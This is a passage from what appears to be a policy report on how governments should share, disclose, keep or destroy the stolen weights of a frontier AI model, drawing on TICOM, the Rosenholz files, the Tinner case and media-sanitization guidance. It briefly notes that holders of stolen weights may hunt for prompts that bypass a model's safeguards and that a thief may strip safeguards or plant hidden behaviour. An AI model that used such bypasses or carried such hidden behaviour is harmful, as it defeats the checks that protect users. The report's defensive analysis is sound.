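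Britain's position worsened over the same period. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations received Mythos 5.1 before its release but AISI did not, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI. TNW repeated the report without verifying it, and Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so this could be one company's choice about one model rather than a general American policy.

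*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, in The Parliament Magazine, quotes two observers who disagreed about how to choose who gets access. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic might be trying to limit leaks by choosing only the best testers, and said AISI had a track record that the EU's AI Office lacked. The French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin argued that the EU needed access "on equal terms". A custodian of recovered weights would hear the same two arguments. Law's is stronger for full copies, because one badly protected copy endangers everyone. Findings are much less dangerous to share, so there is less reason to withhold them from an ally with little experience.

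None of these reports describes Anthropic giving weights to a government. Governments used the model or heard about it, which amounts at most to supervised questions, though the terms of supervision are not public. Even this limited access may have spread to people it was not meant for. The White House imposed the June order partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source cited in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. It is not known how the group might have done so.

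If a model's weights were stolen, the developer would no longer control which governments get a copy and which get less. A government whose request the developer had refused could find the weights on a seized server and have more access than any of the developer's chosen partners.

### The levels in the invented case

Suppose the examiners in the invented case have identified the developer, but nobody has yet traced the two outgoing transfers. The levels below are a proposal based on what each government needs to know and on the cases above.

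| Government | Starting level | Reason to go higher |
|---|---|---|
| Finding state | Inspection, with outside observers | None for a separate copy |
| Home state | Findings, including the hash and logs | Inspection if the thief altered the model |
| Ally that gave the tip | Findings, including the two addresses | Supervised questions about its own defences |

The finding state is the hardest to limit because it already has the weights. Its examiners need to open them to identify them and check for changes, and observers from the home state or a third country could watch. Its security service may want a separate copy, though neither task requires one, which is another reason to seal the drives early.

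The home state needs less than it might expect because the developer still has the original. Officials who want to know what the model can do can ask the company, though it might refuse. They can use the recovered file to check whether the thief changed anything. If its hash matches the original's, the file is unchanged. If it doesn't, they have good reason to inspect the file to find out whether someone removed the safeguards or added a hidden behaviour.

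The ally may know more than the police about the two addresses, so it should see the logs even if it never sees the model. It also has leverage over the others, since a government that gets nothing for a tip may not send another. If it fears an attack with one of the missing copies, it could question the model under supervision to look for flaws in its own software, without creating another full copy.

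If the recovered file is identical to the developer's, the ally can answer these questions by running the original on the developer's own servers, which already have monitoring and limits on use. The seized copies can then stay under seal. This arrangement would also let the developer offer the finding state access to its current model and later versions, which would be better than a frozen copy. ENISA's partial access to Mythos suggests that governments care about having the newest model.

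The offer would be worth little without the home state's agreement, because another order like June's could end the finding state's access. The finding state would therefore want a promise from the home government as well as from the company. Until it gets that promise, it has a reason to keep the copy it found.

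## Deciding whom to tell

A government that receives even a page of test scores from a recovered model learns that somebody stole it. The state that found the model must also decide whether to tell people who will never use it, including judges, legislators and the public. It can tell more people later, but it cannot take the news back, and anyone it tells may alert the thief.

### The developer and its home state

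The developer needs to know most urgently, because the thief may still have a way into its network. A company that finishes a new model every few months could lose the next one the same way. The police can give a useful warning by sharing the file's hash and the date it reached the server, both of which come from their search. If the hash matches one of the developer's versions, the company can look for the leak on the machines that held that version.

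An employee may have helped the thief and could be the first to read a letter sent to the company, so the police should tell one named executive in person. The company will then want to change passwords and suspend suspects, which may alert the thief. A listed company may also have to tell its shareholders. A US securities rule adopted in 2023 gives it four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding the incident is material, though the Attorney General can grant a delay on national security grounds.

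Governments rarely have a duty to warn a company. A 2015 directive obliges US intelligence agencies to warn people of plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but it does not cover stolen property. US agencies have a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they discover. Its 2017 charter generally favours disclosure but lets agreements with foreign partners restrict it. The April 2026 White House memorandum included a plan to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with US companies, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. That plan would not bind a foreign government that had recovered an American company's weights.

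The developer's home state can investigate the thief and press the developer for reference data. It may also demand the weights or make a claim under its export law. Keeping it uninformed seldom works for long once the developer knows, because the developer will probably call its own government the same day.

### Originator control

If the finding state is relying on an ally's tip, it may not be free to warn anyone else, because such tips usually come under originator control, which means the ally must consent before anyone passes them on. Governments write this rule into their agreements for exchanging secrets and usually apply it to summaries as well as originals. A state that breaks the rule may stop receiving tips, though it is unlikely to face a lawsuit.

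In the invented case, an ally's tip led the police to the server. Suppose the ally learned of the server by breaking into the thief's network, where it is still looking for the two missing copies. Its condition is that nobody outside the finding state's police may learn of the theft. The rule could then work like this:

1. The police identify the model and ask the ally for permission to warn the developer.
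2. The ally refuses, because the developer's reaction would show the thief that the server had not simply broken down.
3. The police ask to tell the home state instead, and the ally agrees on the same condition.
4. Officials in the home state now know that someone has robbed one of their own companies, but they cannot tell the company.

Everyone has kept the rule, and the developer is still building its next model on a network that the thief can enter.

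The finding state can argue that the condition covers only the tip, since its police found the file and the logs under their own warrant. The ally may reply that the police would never have looked without its help. It is safer to ask the ally for a "tear line", a short text that the originator has cleared for wider use. One sentence could name the model and the latest date the thief could have taken it. The police can also ask for the ally's refusal to expire after, say, 14 days, so that the ally has to justify extending it.

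Courts sometimes override originator control. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London published seven paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told Britain's Security Service about their treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo Bay detainee. The foreign secretary had argued that publication could lead the United States to share less intelligence. The judges did so largely because an American court had already published findings about his treatment. In 2013 Parliament passed an act that stops claimants from obtaining intelligence material through this kind of lawsuit. A developer could not use such a suit today to make a British agency reveal who had the developer's weights.

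### TICOM

Allies that took no part in the recovery may also want to know about it, for instance because the same thief has attacked their companies. But governments that recover something valuable together often tell nobody else. Britain and the United States told no other country about the German codebreaking material they seized in 1945 in a joint operation called TICOM (Target Intelligence Committee).

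According to *TICOM* (Rezabek, 2012), the British began planning first, and the Americans joined after a senior US signals intelligence officer in Europe heard of the plan. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, gave the teams four aims: to find out how far Germany had broken British and American codes, keep those results from unauthorised people, exploit German methods before the Germans could destroy them, and look for anything useful against Japan.

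Six TICOM teams, staffed mostly from Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, deployed from April 1945. Allied headquarters had ordered its troops to hand over any captured signals intelligence site to the nearest specialist unit, which would seal and guard it until a TICOM team arrived. One team hurried to a castle in the planned Soviet zone that held the German foreign ministry's codebreaking archive. In Bavaria, prisoners who feared that the Allies would hand them to the Soviets dug up seven and a half tons of equipment for intercepting Soviet teleprinter messages, then demonstrated it. The teams also collected about 4,000 documents, weighing five tons.

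The captured material went to Britain, where staff microfilmed it and gave the Americans copies. By May 1946 the US Army had completed a nine-volume study of it. In March of that year, Britain and the United States had signed the agreement now known as UKUSA, under which neither could share communications intelligence with a third country without the other's consent.

Britain and the United States hid TICOM from the Soviet Union, which was still their ally in the spring of 1945, and from countries whose codes the material helped them read. Rezabek names France as one of these countries. The study found that Germany had mastered 122 French code systems, although it had captured many of them after defeating France in 1940. A warning would have let France replace any it still used, but Britain and the United States would then have lost access to them. France was in much the same position as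 a developer whose stolen model a government would like to keep using.

The first published account of TICOM appeared in 1986. In 1992 the director of America's National Security Agency extended the study's classification until 2012, but the agency released the volumes between 1998 and 2009. According to NSA (2016), the agency's final transfer of TICOM records, 71 years after the teams set out, put more than 29,000 pages in the US National Archives.

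The secrecy around TICOM stopped working much earlier against the Soviet Union, the country it mattered most for. The Soviets changed all their codes in 1948 because William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside the US Army's codebreaking service, had betrayed the American effort. Keeping TICOM secret still helped the Americans and British read smaller countries' messages, but Rezabek sees little need for the secrecy after those countries had moved to newer encryption.

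### The Rosenholz files

The CIA shared a later haul more widely, but slowly and on its own terms. The Rosenholz ("rosewood") files are microfilmed index cards from the HVA, the foreign intelligence service of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Nobody has established how the CIA got them. *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality* (2012), a peer-reviewed history, dates the acquisition to between 28 December 1989, when the film left its last trace in the Stasi archives, and 20 January 1993, when President George H. W. Bush, who had been told of it, left office.

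In 1993 the CIA let officers of Germany's domestic intelligence service study the material in the United States and copy cards by hand. They copied 1,929, less than 1% of the total. The material still helped identify "Topas", a spy inside NATO, whom German police arrested that July. The next month Joachim Gauck, who ran the agency that keeps the Stasi's records, asked for the files and received the first of several refusals.

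Germany began to receive its own set in the summer of 2000. BStU's *Sechster Tätigkeitsbericht der Bundesbeauftragten für die Unterlagen des Staatssicherheitsdienstes* (2003), a report by Gauck's former agency, and the 2012 history together give the main terms:

- Germany got only the records with a German connection.
- It received scanned images on 381 CD-ROMs, and the films stayed in the United States.
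- The US government marked the files secret and wanted Germany to handle them according to American law.

The secret marking lasted until June 2003. News reports sometimes date the whole return to July 2003. BStU counted about 290,000 cards with names, 57,400 cards on operations and 2,000 statistical sheets, whereas RFE/RL (2003) described 320,000 files on individual agents. Most of the people named on the cards were not agents, because the HVA kept cards on anyone who interested it. *The "Rosenholz-Archives" Myth and Reality* estimates that the HVA had 6,000 West German agents in its entire history.

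The marking delayed work to make the files usable. The search index had so many errors that the archive had to check every record, which it could not do on a large scale until the restrictions ended. DW's *"Rosewood" Spy Files Open for Researchers* (2004) reports that journalists and historians gained access in March 2004. The authorities had already investigated hundreds of agents, but the ten-year limit on prosecuting espionage had passed, as DW's *Files Could Shed New Light on East German Spies* (2003) reported. Because the HVA closed in 1990, most of those ten years had passed before the first disks arrived.

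The CIA also gave other countries records about their own citizens. In February 2000 a German official asked the Nordic ambassadors whether their governments would object to Germany receiving those records too. Norway and Sweden agreed. Finland wanted full access to any records about Finland and a promise that only serious researchers would use them. Nothing came of the request. Britain refused to give Germany its part of the records, according to *Britain won't give Germany Stasi piles*, which cites The Guardian.

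Finland's security police misread a record in Finland's own share, did not consult experts and publicly accused a diplomat, Alpo Rusi, who later won a slander case against the state. An ally that received only the two addresses from the seized server could similarly misread them and accuse the wrong person.

### Courts

A prosecution can punish the thief and lead to an order confiscating the weights. But the defendant may ask how the police found the server, and an honest answer would reveal the ally's tip.

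Judges can protect such evidence through redaction, which removes or replaces the sensitive details, or by closing part of the trial to the public. The US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out the steps:

1. Prosecutors privately show the judge the secret material that the defence would normally receive. They propose to delete details, substitute a summary or admit the facts that the details would prove.
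2. The defence gives notice before the trial of any secret information it expects to reveal.
3. The judge decides what the defence can use and whether a substitute would serve it about as well. The Attorney General can require a closed hearing.
4. If the government still refuses to release something the defence needs, the judge can dismiss some or all of the charges.

Defendants can exploit the last step by demanding secrets that the government would rather drop the case than reveal, a tactic called graymail.

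English courts can close much of a trial. In 2014 the Court of Appeal allowed the core of Erol Incedal's terrorism trial to take place in private. It let a small group of journalists attend, but they could not report what they heard.

A court in the invented case could treat each piece of evidence differently.

| Evidence | How the court could hear it | What the defence could challenge |
|---|---|---|
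| Hashes and the examiner's comparison | In public | Whether the file is the developer's model |
| Transfer logs | In public, without the two addresses | The times and sizes of the transfers |
| The weights | Under seal, with access for a defence expert | The examiner's methods |
| The ally's tip | As a summary, in a closed session | Whether the police had grounds for the search |

The prosecutors would still need the ally's consent for the summary. If the ally refuses, they can try to prove the theft using only evidence from the server. Hiding the tip from the judge as well would be a serious mistake, because the defence could not properly challenge the search and the case might collapse if the tip were later revealed.

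### Legislators

Legislators can stop a government from quietly keeping a recovered model for its own use. They can also press for disclosure when officials have become used to secrecy. In the Rosenholz case, members of four parliamentary groups, from the government and the opposition, signed a joint letter asking for the secret marking to be removed. The main drawback of telling legislators is the risk of leaks, which a government can reduce by briefing a small committee in a secure room.

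US law requires the executive to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but a police seizure may fall outside that duty. Originator control, which requires the consent of whoever supplied information before it is shared further, can also prevent overseers from seeing it. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, could not inspect a report on how Europol handled requests for bank data because the United States refused consent.

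Legislators who hear nothing from governments can ask the companies. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about every known attempt by China or another hostile party to illegally access their weights, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. But if a foreign government had recovered a company's weights and told nobody, the company could truthfully answer that it knew of no theft.

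### The public and the suspected thief

A public announcement lets other developers look for the same kind of break-in and lets hosting companies search their disks for the file's hash. But anyone who wants a frontier model also learns that stolen copies may be for sale.

Naming a suspect can also strain diplomatic relations. In a September 2026 advisory, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The advisory told other developers what to look for, but it also showed the accused firms which of their methods the agencies had noticed. Nine days after the first reports, Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United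 States tried to constrain Chinese models.

The thief should normally be the last to hear what the police know, because a thief who still has a copy can send it elsewhere within hours. Seizing the server will still give some warning, since the thief will find it offline. The police could ask the hosting company to report a hardware fault, which might gain them a few days.

The finding state can have reasons to approach a suspect before an arrest. If the suspect is a foreign government, the finding state could privately offer not to accuse it publicly in exchange for its copies. Accusing it first would remove that incentive. But the finding state could not be sure it had received every copy.

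### Secrecy and officials who hold copies

The argument for secrecy is strongest in the first days after a seizure. The ally's source may still be inside the thief's network, and the thief does not know that the police have the two addresses. Both advantages shrink as the thief grows suspicious or moves the copies.

Secrecy also makes it harder to collect the copies that governments hold. A prosecutor or a technician at a backup site cannot obey an order to surrender a file if they don't know about the order. Switzerland missed copies for this reason when it secretly ordered the destruction of the nuclear weapon designs it held.

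A government can tell its officials to surrender a file without telling them what it is. The notice needs only the file's hash, its approximate size, an instruction not to open or copy any match, and a telephone number. Administrators can search their systems for the hash. If the notice leaked, most readers would learn nothing from it, but the thief could match the hash to the stolen file and learn that the police had found it. The police should therefore send the notice first to the offices that handled the case, and widen the search after following up the two addresses.

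## Returning, keeping or destroying the weights

Once the governments have finished the study they agreed on, whoever has the right to dispose of the seized copies must decide what happens to them. The developer may want them back, and a security service may want to keep one. Destroying them all would remove the risk that someone steals them again, but it could ruin the case against the original thief.

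### The MiG-25 in Japan

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet air force pilot, landed a MiG-25 interceptor at Hakodate airport in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. The MiG-25 was one of the fastest aircraft in service, and Western engineers had never examined one. The Soviet Union demanded the plane back, but Japan kept it as evidence of an airspace violation and let American specialists help study it.

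An American transport plane carried the partly dismantled aircraft to a base north-east of Tokyo later that month. The specialists found that the MiG was mostly nickel steel rather than lighter titanium and that its radar used vacuum tubes. It was very fast in a straight line but much less agile than Western analysts had feared. A Soviet ship collected the aircraft in 30 crates on 15 November, ten weeks after the landing.

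Japan returned the MiG-25, but both Japan and the United States kept what they had learned from it. The Soviet Union treated the design as compromised and later fitted its MiG-25s with a new radar.

Returning stolen weights would undo little of the harm, because the finding state could keep a copy and go on studying it. Anyone who has held the weights may also have used them to search for prompts that get past the model's safeguards, and some of those prompts could work on the version the developer sells. The developer could respond by retraining or replacing the model.

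The developer does not need an unaltered copy back, and returning it would create another chance of theft. An altered copy is more useful to the developer because it may be the only evidence of what the thief changed. Even then, the developer's engineers could examine it in the vault of the state that found it and watch it being destroyed there.

### The smallpox stocks

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to one of two approved sites. These are now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. WHO inspects both, and a committee of experts reviews the research they propose.

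WHO's advisers first proposed destroying these last stocks by the end of 1993. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, later moved the date to June 1999. A month before the deadline, it let the two laboratories keep the virus for further research, and it has put off destruction ever since.

Supporters of keeping the smallpox stocks argue that researchers need live virus to test new drugs and vaccines properly, and that a hidden stock may exist elsewhere. Opponents worry that the virus could escape from one of the two laboratories, and point out that scientists have already recorded its genetic sequence. In 2017 Canadian researchers disclosed that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. If someone could rebuild smallpox the same way, destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone, but there would also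 be less reason to keep them.

A security service could argue similarly for keeping stolen weights, on the grounds that two copies may still be missing and defenders need something to test against. The argument is weaker for weights as long as the developer can run the original for anyone preparing a defence. It would be stronger if the developer had retired and deleted the model. A smallpox outbreak would also do more harm each year because fewer people are immune, whereas a stolen model falls further behind the newest ones.

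The smallpox stocks also show how a temporary arrangement can become permanent. WHO cannot force the United States or Russia to destroy its samples, and the samples stay where they are whenever the member states fail to agree. Governments that let someone keep a copy of the weights should instead require the holder to destroy it on a fixed date unless every party agrees to an extension.

On 1 July 2014, staff of the US Food and Drug Administration found a cardboard box of vials in a cold room on a government research campus near Washington. Six of the vials contained smallpox virus, and CDC scientists grew live virus from two of them. The samples were about sixty years old, so the worldwide collection of smallpox stocks had missed them, even though the United States took part in it. No one seems to have hidden them. The CDC destroyed them in February 2015 with WHO observers present.

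Swiss officials had a similar surprise in 2008, ten months after their government destroyed a large collection of nuclear files.

### The order to destroy the Tinner files

The Tinner case is the main precedent for destroying digital files that a state has seized. The fullest account is *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. The delegation's parent committees, the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen (2010), published its account of later events.

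Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco were Swiss engineers who made equipment for A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which supplied the weapon designs that Libya handed over under seal. By 2003 they were also working for the CIA. German authorities detained Urs on 8 October 2004, and Switzerland's attorney general opened an investigation five days later, according to the European Court of Human Rights judgment *Affaire Tinner c. Suisse* (2011). Swiss police seized papers and computer drives from the family.

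In July 2006 the US attorney general told the Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, that the seized material included designs for nuclear weapons. Accounts differ on how much of it the United States wanted. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation describes a proposal to place the designs with a state that could lawfully have nuclear weapons, where Swiss prosecutors could go on using them. Blocher later told documentary makers that the Americans had wanted thousands of case files and that he had refused, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*.

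The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, never discussed the proposal to store the designs abroad. On 14 November 2007 it secretly ordered officials to destroy everything they had seized from the Tinners, including all copies, by the end of the year. It relied on emergency powers in the constitution. Collecting the files took until late December, and the federal police destroyed them in February 2008 under IAEA supervision. Later government notices date the destruction to 2007, the year of the order.

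The public learned of the destruction in May 2008. Arms Control Today's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that Swiss President Pascal Couchepin said the files had included nuclear weapon designs, centrifuge blueprints and guided missile plans. The government argued that Switzerland could not keep the files any longer without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that terrorists or another state might get hold of them.

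The delegation rejected both arguments. It found that the treaty barred Switzerland from keeping weapon designs permanently, but not from using them as evidence in a trial. It also found that the Federal Council first considered the danger 16 months after the justice ministry learned of the designs, when there was no specific threat and the government could still have improved security. The government destroyed the rest of the evidence too, because nobody had separated out the dangerous pages in time.

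Many people in Switzerland suspected another motive, and the prosecutors told a Swiss court in 2008 that one had to assume the government had acted under American pressure. The delegation called the order disproportionate. It concluded that the Federal Council had preferred to satisfy the United States by getting rid of all the evidence, and had not identified any specific diplomatic harm this would prevent.

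No treaty forbids states from possessing stolen weights, so a government that wanted to destroy them could not make the treaty argument. It could still cite the risk of theft, but it would face the delegation's question of whether better security would have been enough.

### The copies in the archive

On 16 December 2008, the prosecutor in charge of the Tinner case found a forgotten set of copies in his office's archive. The set consisted of a police report from May 2006 and 39 folders of attachments, some of which contained weapon designs.

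The copies existed because the police, while copying the report for themselves, offered the prosecutors a set. The prosecutors' office accepted to save itself the copying, and put the set in the archive because it was short of space. Administrative staff arranged this without telling the prosecutor in charge. The justice minister did not yet know that the designs existed, and nobody had reason to think that a copy would matter.

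The delegation thought officials could have found the set in 2007 if they had traced who had made, passed on and stored copies. Other copies survived because they had been sent to the federal courts during the Tinners' appeals. In April 2009 the Federal Criminal Court wrote to the justice ministry that it held such papers and asked what security they needed. The ministry did not answer, and later said the letter had never arrived.

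Albright and Rietz add in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Switzerland had shared evidence with many other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA, and that the order did not bind any of them. They say enough evidence resurfaced for the prosecutors to rebuild a compelling case.

The following figures from the case can appear to conflict, but they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What happened to it |
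|---|---|---|
| About 500 gigabytes, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives | Digital files that the government destroyed | Police destroyed them in February 2008 |
| 39 folders | Attachments that the prosecutor found in 2008 | The investigating judge received 24 in May 2009 |
| 103 pages | Weapon designs in those folders | The government ordered their destruction in June 2009 |
| 58 pages | The same designs without duplicates | The government destroyed them in March 2013 |

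The figures in the first row come from Albright and Rietz. Their institute had assisted the Swiss prosecutors, who opposed the destruction, so it was well placed to know the size of the loss but was not neutral. Together, the drives held about as much data as a compressed copy of the model in the invented case.

### The dispute with judges and parliament

This time the Federal Council decided to keep most of the papers. In February 2009 it asked the IAEA to pick out the documents that the treaty covered and take them away. An IAEA expert marked the weapon designs and the papers on uranium enrichment in March, but would not rule on what the law required. Meanwhile, the head of the Federal Office of Justice forbade the prosecutors to tell the investigating judge what they had found. The judge learned of it on 1 April, when the government made it public.

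The IAEA gave its legal view on 10 June. It said that a state without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess documents of this kind, but that its reason for having them mattered, and Switzerland had them for a prosecution. The agency said Switzerland should restrict access to people who strictly needed it. After the prosecution, further access would not be justified, and destroying the documents would be safest. The agency added that international law did not forbid Switzerland to have the enrichment papers, and it declined to take custody of anything.

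On 24 June the Federal Council ordered the justice ministry to replace the 103 pages with sheets describing each page's contents, and then destroy the originals. The courts, the prosecutors and the defence could read the sheets and the enrichment papers and take handwritten notes, but could not copy them. The ministry's press release *Fall Tinner* (EJPD, 2009) argued that the sheets would let prosecutors judge the importance of the missing pages.

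The Federal Criminal Court objected the same day, because a fair trial might require the designs themselves. The delegation also objected, finding that criminal procedure already provided ways to keep evidence secret and that a sovereign state should be able to guard fewer than a hundred pages.

In July the investigating judge demanded the files, and the Federal Council refused. The court told him to use force if necessary and to keep the papers under seal. On 9 July he searched federal police premises with the help of the Bern cantonal police. He did not get the files but took a safe that he believed held the keys to them. The ministry replied that his seizure order had no effect because nobody could appeal against an emergency order of the Federal Council.

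The government also twice corrected its account of which papers it meant to destroy. In the first correction, on 2 July, it added folder 10, which described the Tinners' work with American intelligence. In the second, it explained that the Federal Council wanted to withhold the folder from the court, not destroy it. When the delegation's vice-president went to see the folder, the official in charge at first demanded the minister's consent, although the constitution gives the delegation unrestricted access.

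On 15 July an IAEA expert confirmed that the replacement sheets accurately described the originals. He also told the delegation's president that the designs did not include everything needed to build a weapon. Days earlier, the ministry had warned that someone could use the designs to build weapons that would endanger millions of lives.

The government then postponed destroying the pages. Hirter's *Causa Tinner* records that the Federal Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' demand for unrestricted access in early 2010. The pages survived until the end of the case, but the court could use only the descriptions.

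### The trial and the destruction of 2013

The Tinners pleaded guilty in September 2012 under a bargain that spared them any more time in prison. The judges thought the sentences too light but accepted them, partly because a full trial might have collapsed. Albright and Rietz, who attended, report that the court's president criticised the destruction of the records. Most of the family's financial records, which had posed no nuclear danger, were gone, so the court could not establish how much the family had earned from the smuggling or from the CIA.

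The defence had lost evidence too. Urs and Marco complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their lawyers had never been able to examine the destroyed files, whereas the police and prosecutors had about four years to search them for incriminating material.

After the judgments became final, the government destroyed the 58 pages and most of the enrichment papers in front of IAEA representatives. The IAEA received a small number of the enrichment papers at its request. The Département fédéral de justice et police's *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013) announced that no document covered by the government's orders remained in Switzerland. The IAEA representatives could confirm the destruction they saw, but they could not confirm that no such documents remained in the country.

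Swiss officials replaced whole pages of the Tinner files with sheets describing what they had removed. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* calls these sheets "filler text", which wrongly suggests that officials rewrote sensitive passages. A similar description of stolen weights could serve a court better than the Swiss sheets did. It would contain the file's hash, its size, the examiner's comparison with the developer's model and the results of agreed tests. If the hash matched the original's, a defence expert could repeat the tests on the developer's own copy years after the seized one was gone. If the thief had altered the file, the developer would have no matching copy to test, so the court would need the seized file itself until the last appeal.

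### Erasing and destroying drives

Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the drive's index and leaves the data in place until something else overwrites it. NIST's current advice on getting rid of data, the second revision of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (September 2025), defines three methods.

| Method | How it works | What it protects against | Can the drive be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
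| Clear | Overwrites every place the user can reach, or resets the device | Ordinary recovery software | Yes |
| Purge | Uses the drive's own erase commands, deletes its encryption key or demagnetises it | The best laboratory techniques | Usually |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or grinds up the drive | The best laboratory techniques | No |

Clearing is not enough for a solid-state drive. The drive keeps moving data around and holds some cells in reserve to avoid wearing out any one part of the chip. When a user overwrites a file, the old version may survive in cells that the computer cannot address. Demagnetising does not help either, because these drives store data as electric charge.

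The drive's own erase command should reach the hidden cells if the manufacturer implemented it properly. In 2011 researchers at the University of California, San Diego tested several solid-state drives and found one that reported a successful erasure when all its data was still intact.

Deleting the encryption key, which NIST calls cryptographic erase, takes seconds. It works only if the drive never stored the data unencrypted and no copy of the key survives elsewhere. In the invented case the police found a readable file, so encrypting it now and deleting the key would leave the unencrypted version on the drive. Some drives encrypt everything internally from the start, which avoids this problem but again means trusting the manufacturer. The method suits a copy that the governments encrypted onto a new drive with a split key. If all three shares are needed to rebuild the key, destroying one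 is enough, provided nobody has copied that share or saved the rebuilt key.

Governments would do best to purge the drives and then grind them up. New drives cost almost nothing compared with the model, and witnesses can watch a drive being ground up but cannot see whether an erase command worked. The US National Security Agency requires grinding solid-state storage into pieces no more than 2 millimetres across. If a chip of 100 square millimetres holds 125 gigabytes, a 2-millimetre square of it could hold about 5 gigabytes. That fragment would be extraordinarily difficult to read and would contain only 0.5% of a 1-terabyte model, which is useless alone. A fragment of the same size could hold thousands of complete documents, so fine grinding matters even more for logs and reports.

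The police must also deal with the machines that ran the model. A computer that runs short of memory may write parts of the weights to its drive, and some programs save a converted version of the model so that it loads faster. Those drives should also be listed on the copy register. NIST recommends a certificate for every item wiped or destroyed, recording its serial number, the method, the date and the person responsible. The police can then match each certificate to a copy on the register.

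### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly made companies delete AI models that they owned but had allegedly trained by misusing people's data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the resulting models within 90 days. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over children's data.

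The companies had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that they had deleted the models. The FTC can demand more documents and fine a company that breaks an order, but it did not require an outside examiner to watch the deletion or search their disks. This may be enough for a company whose employees could report it and whose regulator can take it to court. Another government's security service has much less to fear from making a false statement, so a sworn statement alone would be weak evidence that it had destroyed stolen weights.

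The orders are more useful as a guide to what should be on the list. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with them. An order to destroy stolen weights should likewise cover compressed and retrained versions and any model that a government laboratory trained on the recovered model's answers. The 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition on shoppers, also required the company to tell outside firms to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them.

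### The order of steps in the invented case

Switzerland destroyed evidence before the court had used it, and it did so before anyone had listed the copies. The police in the invented case can avoid both mistakes by working in this order:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** A judge forbids anyone to destroy any of the material. The police add any payment records and messages to the separate log file.
2. **Finish the comparison.** When the trusted examiner has reported whether the models match, the examiner erases the two files used for the test, numbers 5 and 6 in the register.
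3. **Finish the agreed study.** The governments run the tests on their list by a fixed date. The police then destroy the working copy, number 4, together with the drives of the machines that ran it.
4. **Write the description for the court.** The prosecution and the defence check it against the weights while the weights still exist.
5. **Reduce the number of copies.** With the judge's permission, the police destroy the backup, number 3. The server file and the forensic image, numbers 1 and 2, stay under seal.
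6. **Destroy the rest.** After the last appeal, the police purge and grind up the remaining drives in front of witnesses from the developer and the home state, who check each serial number against the register.

These steps could take years. The Tinner investigation opened in 2004, and the last papers survived until 2013. If the governments think keeping a readable model in an evidence store for that long is too risky, the judge could let them encrypt one copy under a split key and destroy the readable copies early. The defence would have to agree that the encrypted copy was an adequate substitute, or at least have a chance to object.

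If an intelligence service recovered the weights and nobody will stand trial, steps 4 and 5 do not apply, and the service can destroy its copies as soon as the study ends. No judge would enforce that date, so the government should give the job to an oversight committee with the right to inspect the vault. The Swiss delegation had such a right, but it only learned of the order to destroy the files in the month the police carried it out.

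The police may also have to take these steps out of order. If an attacker were about to overrun the evidence store, the police would be justified in destroying the weights at once, since the developer has the original. They should therefore complete the hash, the separate log file and at least a first version of the court's description early in the case.

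## Checking that no copies remain

Witnesses who watch the last seized drive go through a grinder can confirm that it was destroyed, but not whether somebody copied the weights a year earlier. Nuclear inspectors call a state's declaration correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A register of copies can be correct in every entry and still omit a surviving copy, just as Swiss officials overlooked the folders in the archive and the worldwide collection of smallpox stocks missed six vials near Washington.

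### Proving that a device is empty

Governments may not want to destroy every machine that handled the weights. If a state ran the model in a working data centre, hundreds of drives could hold traces of it, and the owner will want to keep using them. The drives are easy to erase, but a foreign inspector will want more proof that the erasure worked than the machines' own reports.

A proof of secure erasure gets around this by making the machine store something else. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed the method for cheap devices such as sensors. It relies on memory having a fixed size, so that once new data fills it, nothing else fits. The simplest version has three steps:

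1. The inspector's computer generates as much random data as the device can hold and sends it over.
2. The device writes this data over everything it has stored.
3. The device sends the data back, and the inspector checks that it matches.

Nobody can compress random data, so a device that had kept part of the old file would have run out of room and could not return all the data. The inspector must choose the data, because an owner could supply the model itself in encrypted form, which looks the same as random data.

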